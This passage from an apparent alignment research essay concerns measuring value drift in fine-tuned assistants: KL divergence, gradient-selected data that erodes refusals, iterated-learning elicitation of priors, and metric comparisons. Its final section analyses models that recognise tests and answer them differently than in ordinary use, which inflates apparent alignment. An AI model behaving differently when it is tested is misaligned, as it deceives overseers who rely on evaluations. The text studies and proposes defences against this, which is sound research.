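Even a complete return to the pretraining distribution would not restore human values. In the film-review experiment, it would restore the mix of praise and complaint in the base model's training text, which has little to do with what people value. The safety experiment tests something closer to values, but a base model may continue a harmful request with a harmful answer because documents that contain such a request often contain the answer. Many people would refuse to help if someone asked them directly. An assistant that loses its refusals can therefore become less like people in how it responds to such requests, even as its outputs move closer to the distribution of human text.

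### Which training examples send a model back

Measurements from both references are rare. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made them in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, while studying why harmless training data can weaken a model's safety. They suspected that most of the damage comes from a few examples with large gradients, which change the weights most. They fine-tuned two post-trained models on 3,000 of 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, choosing those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median gradient, or a random set. The last column of the table gives the share of harmful test requests that succeeded.

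| Model and training examples | KL, pretrained model | KL, aligned model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

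Fine-tuning on examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and farther from their aligned ones than fine-tuning on the other examples did. The comparison lacks the KL between each aligned model and its pretrained version before fine-tuning, which would settle whether the models moved back toward the pretrained versions. If that KL was 0.80 for Llama, all three runs moved back toward the pretrained model, but if it was 0.45, all three moved away from it, and the run with large gradients moved away least. The Llama results make a return more likely, since the runs that moved farthest from the aligned model ended up closest to the pretrained one.

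Some of the movement may be a change of style. Bach and colleagues describe the examples with large gradients as mostly short-answer tasks, whose expected replies are much terser than the assistant's usual ones. Learning to answer briefly could bring a model's token probabilities closer to those of its pretrained version without changing its values. The rise in successful harmful requests (from 2.1% and 3.2% before fine-tuning) shows that safety behaviour also changed, but not how much of the KL came from that change.

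Bach and colleagues also looked for a return in the weights by comparing each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones, using only the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the cosine similarity was 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those near the median. In one part of Llama's last layer, the figures were 0.104 and 0.102. The middle layers showed no difference. They call this evidence preliminary, and the Llama gap is too small to explain much.

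### Iterated learning

Researchers can try to draw out a model's prior with iterated learning instead of waiting for the model to return to it. "Prior" here has its technical meaning, the probability that a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. In iterated learning, one learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and generates new data from that hypothesis for the next learner, who does the same. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that under certain conditions the chain settles on the learners' prior, wherever it started.

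The core of the proof is short. Let P(h) be the prior and P(d | h) the probability that hypothesis h produces data d. If one learner's hypothesis follows the prior, the data it generates follow

P(d) = Σₕ P(d | h) · P(h)

The next learner samples its hypothesis h′ from P(h′ | d), so its hypotheses follow

Σ_d P(h′ | d) · P(d) = P(h′)

This is the prior again, so a chain that has reached the prior stays there. It also reaches the prior from any starting point, provided it can get from every hypothesis to every other and doesn't cycle through them in a fixed order.

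Suppose each learner has to guess whether a speaker favours or opposes a policy, and its prior is 70% for "favours". It sees one statement, which matches the speaker's view 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the learner then believes that the speaker favours the policy with probability 95% after a supportive statement and 21% after a critical one. If it samples its guess from these probabilities, the share of chains that guess "favours" develops like this:

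| Step | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chains start with "opposes" | 0% | 28% | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| All chains start with "favours" | 100% | 88% | 76% | 72% | 70% |

The starting point has almost no influence after ten steps. But the result depends on learners sampling their answers. If every learner instead picks the more probable answer, it repeats what the statement suggests, and the chains settle at 50%. When the statements match the speaker's view only 60% of the time, such a learner always guesses "favours", and the chains settle at 100%. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information passes between learners.

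The proof also requires that all learners share one prior and know the process that generates the data. Copies of the same language model meet the shared-prior condition better than people do. It is much less clear whether a language model samples from anything like a Bayesian posterior.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried the method on GPT-4. They told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps and repeated the procedure for other everyday quantities, for coin flips and for the strength of causes. The distributions broadly resembled those from human chains. The researchers judged this by eye, because the human results were available only as published graphs.

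People tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned because they assume modern lifespans, while GPT-4 gave more realistic figures. A model can therefore become more accurate by moving away from a human prior, at least on questions of fact.

These chains measured a post-trained model's prior, and none of the quantities they covered was a value. A researcher could adapt the coin-flip version by showing the model ten people's answers to a moral question, asking how many of 100 people would agree, and drawing ten new answers at that rate for the next round. Running the same chains on the base model, the assistant and a later checkpoint would show whether the later checkpoint's prior had moved back toward the base model's. But the chains would measure the model's prior about what people say, which could stay the same while the model's own answers changed.

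*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed how such a chain can settle on a false prior. In the GPT-4 experiment, the coin-flip chains ended near all heads or no heads, as human chains do. Cui and Yu point out that a model with no prior could produce the same result by repeating the proportion it has just seen. Given 3 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 30 in 100, and the next ten flips are drawn at that rate. Eventually a draw contains 0 or 10 heads, and the proportion can't change after that. On average, 30% of chains that start from 3 heads in 10 end at all heads and 70% at none, so the split reflects only the starting value.

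To detect this, they vary the starting value and compare where the chains end. GPT-4o mini's coin-flip results depended on the starting value, so they can't be taken as its prior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains settled around a fair coin from every start. On life expectancy, all six models passed the test. But a model can also pass for reasons other than having a prior. GPT-4o's coin chains ended near all heads from every start, which Cui and Yu attribute partly to the model avoiding predictions of zero heads rather than to a belief in biased coins. The method may be least reliable for heavily post-trained models, because preference optimisation can concentrate a model's probability on a few answers.

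Researchers can also study where chains end without assuming that a model has a prior. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text 50 times in a row. They then fitted a line that predicts a property of the final text, such as toxicity, from its value x₀ in the original:

final value = I + s · x₀

If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value, so the attraction is as strong as possible. If s is 1, differences between the original texts persist in full. The point of attraction is where the final value equals the original one, at I / (1 − s). With I = 0.05 and s = 0.2, it is 0.0625. Perez and colleagues found that fine-tuning can shift this point and change the strength of the attraction. The attraction was also stronger for open-ended tasks, so an end point describes a model on a particular task, not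 the model alone.

Retraining the model at each step of a chain can also distort the results. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the previous copy's output for ten generations. A measure of how systematically form follows meaning in the text rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth unless the researchers filtered the output for quality. Rare forms tend to disappear from such chains, and rare moral views probably would too. The views that remain at the end are therefore not reliable evidence of the model's original values, still less of people's values. Zhu and Griffiths avoided this problem by leaving the weights unchanged.

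### What each metric would show

The table compares four ways an assistant may change: it may adopt a new style without changing its values, return to its base model, take on another human-like character, or acquire non-human values. E marks predictions based on experiments, R those based on reasoning, and E/R those that experiments only partly support.

| Change | KL from assistant and base | Weights and activations | Persona projections | Value survey, with human answers | Stance shares | Fitted utilities |
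|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style | Rises from assistant; may go either way from base, because every token counts (R) | Distance from assistant rises, whatever the cause (R) | Can move, because the Assistant Axis tracks manner (E) | Little change, because only the chosen option counts (R) | Usually a small change, larger if the style removes refusals (E/R) | Little change, because only the choice counts (R) |
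| Return to base | Rises from assistant, falls from base (E/R) | Distance from base falls if training undoes earlier changes (E/R) | No fixed direction, because a base model has characters at both ends (R) | Nearer to base; nearer to people only if the base was (E/R) | Approach the base's shares (E/R) | Approach the base's, if its choices are coherent enough to fit (R) |
| Another human-like character | Rises from assistant; from base, depends on how common the character is (R) | Distance from assistant rises, with no sign of which character (R) | Moves along the character's direction, if the researcher has one (E) | Moves, but stays close to some respondents (E/R) | Move toward the character's views (E) | New ranking, close to some people's (E/R) |
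| Non-human values | Rises from assistant, but barely if the values show on few prompts (R) | Distance from assistant rises, with no sign of what changed (R) | May move as it would for a human role, or not at all (E/R) | Far from every respondent, if the questions cover the values (R) | May shift, but a label doesn't show whether people share the view (R) | New ranking; only people's answers to the same choices show it is non-human (E/R) |

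The experiments marked E mostly tested one metric at a time. Projections on the Assistant Axis moved when users asked for a particular author's voice and when the model played a role. DPO on pairs with opposed values shifted stance shares. The predictions for a return draw on Ji and colleagues' classifier scores and Bach and colleagues' KL figures and gradients, but neither gives a complete measurement from the assistant and its base. No prediction for non-human values rests on experiments alone. A useful experiment would train four copies of a small assistant, one for each kind of change, and apply every metric to all of them.

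Weight and activation distances help least in telling drift from a return to the human-like prior. The distance from the assistant rises in every row of the table, so only a fall in the distance from the base indicates which way the model has moved. Persona projections can identify a character if the researcher already has a direction for it, but the Assistant Axis alone can't distinguish a human character such as a hermit from a nonhuman one such as a leviathan.

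### The smallest sufficient set

A researcher can separate all four changes with one set of answers from the later checkpoint by comparing it with answers from the assistant, the base model and individual people. The researcher asks the checkpoint questions about values, gives it choices to make, and sorts its answers into classes. KL divergence can then measure how much the share of answers in each class differs from the shares for the assistant and the base model. For people, the researcher can measure the distance to the respondents with the closest answers.

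If only the model's style has changed, its answer shares match the assistant's within sampling error. If it has returned to the human-like prior, its shares differ from the assistant's and are closer to the base model's. A new human-like character also answers differently from the assistant, but its profile is about as close to some respondents' profiles as people's are to one another. If the model has non-human values, its profile is farther from the nearest respondent's than almost any person's is from the nearest other person's.

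The comparison with the assistant is still necessary because a model's answers can reverse without changing its distance from the base model or from people. If the base model and people both say yes 50% of the time, a model that goes from saying yes 90% of the time to 10% is as far from them as before.

To tell a return from a new character, the researcher has to check whether the range of answers has come back and whether answers to different questions correlate as they do in the base model. Averages aren't enough. In the earlier example of a base model whose speakers are split between strong support and strong opposition, a neutral assistant that becomes a firm supporter gets closer to the base model in total variation distance, but a real return would bring back the opponents too.

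Drift and return can also overlap. A checkpoint that took on the character of the paperclip-making AI would have gone back to part of the base model's repertoire but also acquired non-human values. A comparison with the base model alone might make this look like a return to the human-like prior.

### Models that answer tests differently

All this assumes that a model answers test questions as it would answer the same questions in ordinary use. If it recognises a test and changes its answers, the measured share of yes is

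m = r · t + (1 − r) · u

where r is the share of test prompts that it recognises, t is its rate of yes when it recognises a test, and u is its rate in ordinary use. Suppose t is 70%, the same as among people, and u is 20%. A checkpoint that recognises a fifth of the tests scores 30%. A later one that recognises nine tenths scores 65%. The measured distance from people shrinks from 40 points to 5, although in ordinary use both checkpoints are 50 points away. A better ability to recognise tests would thus look like a move toward human values.

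This error can affect survey, stance and utility measurements, as well as KL when the prompts come from a test set. Iterated learning is probably vulnerable too, because its repetitive questions don't look much like real requests. Comparing with the base model doesn't cancel the error, since the base model may not respond to tests in the same way. Weight distance is unaffected, but it gives no information about values.

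The most direct remedy is to replay prompts from real conversations. Unless tools or other clues reveal the replay, the model's input is the same as it was in the original conversation. A developer can run a sample of these prompts through the assistant, the base model and the later checkpoint, sort the responses into classes, and see whether the changes match those on the test questions. A large mismatch would mean that the test results don't represent ordinary use.

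But real conversations have no human answers for comparison. The developer could still detect a change of style or a return to the base model, but couldn't tell a new human-like character from non-human values. That is the distinction that matters most if a model behaves well only in tests. To make it, researchers would have to give people some of the same prompts and classify their replies in the same way.
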